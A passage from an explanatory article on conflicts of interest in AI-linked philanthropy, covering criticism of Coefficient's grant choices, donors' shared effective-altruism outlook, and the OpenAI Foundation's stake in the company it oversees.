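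Elmore's accusation is hard to judge from a refusal alone, because Coefficient turns down many proposals and its staff may simply think that protests against AI companies don't work. A fairer test would compare how often it funds groups whose success would hurt AI companies with how often it funds equally capable groups whose success would not. Some evidence goes against the critics. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which printed Elmore's charge and disclosed the connection. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, though a company can support the rules it finds easiest to follow.

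The critics have a stronger case when they worry that donors all think alike. Many people at Anthropic, at Coefficient and in the organisations they fund share a background in effective altruism and similar ideas about which risks matter, and selling every share would not change that. Muehlhauser's doubt about ideas without rich backers has proved partly right in an unexpected way. AI safety now has some of the richest backers in the world, but they mainly support versions of it that are compatible with building advanced AI. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who criticises effective altruism, still wants Anthropic's employees to spend their money on reforming their own industry, since they understand it better than they understand poverty abroad.

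The OpenAI Foundation has the sharpest conflict, because it is supposed to control the company that supplies nearly all its wealth. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", which is about as broad as the Ford Foundation's charter. In October, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced the second round of its fund for communities, which gave $50 million to 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and news organisations. It would be hard to show that such grants depart from the mission. The Ford Foundation had sold all its Ford stock by 1974, which ended its dependence on one company. The OpenAI Foundation could sell shares too, but its directors may be reluctant to reduce its stake in a company they are meant to oversee.
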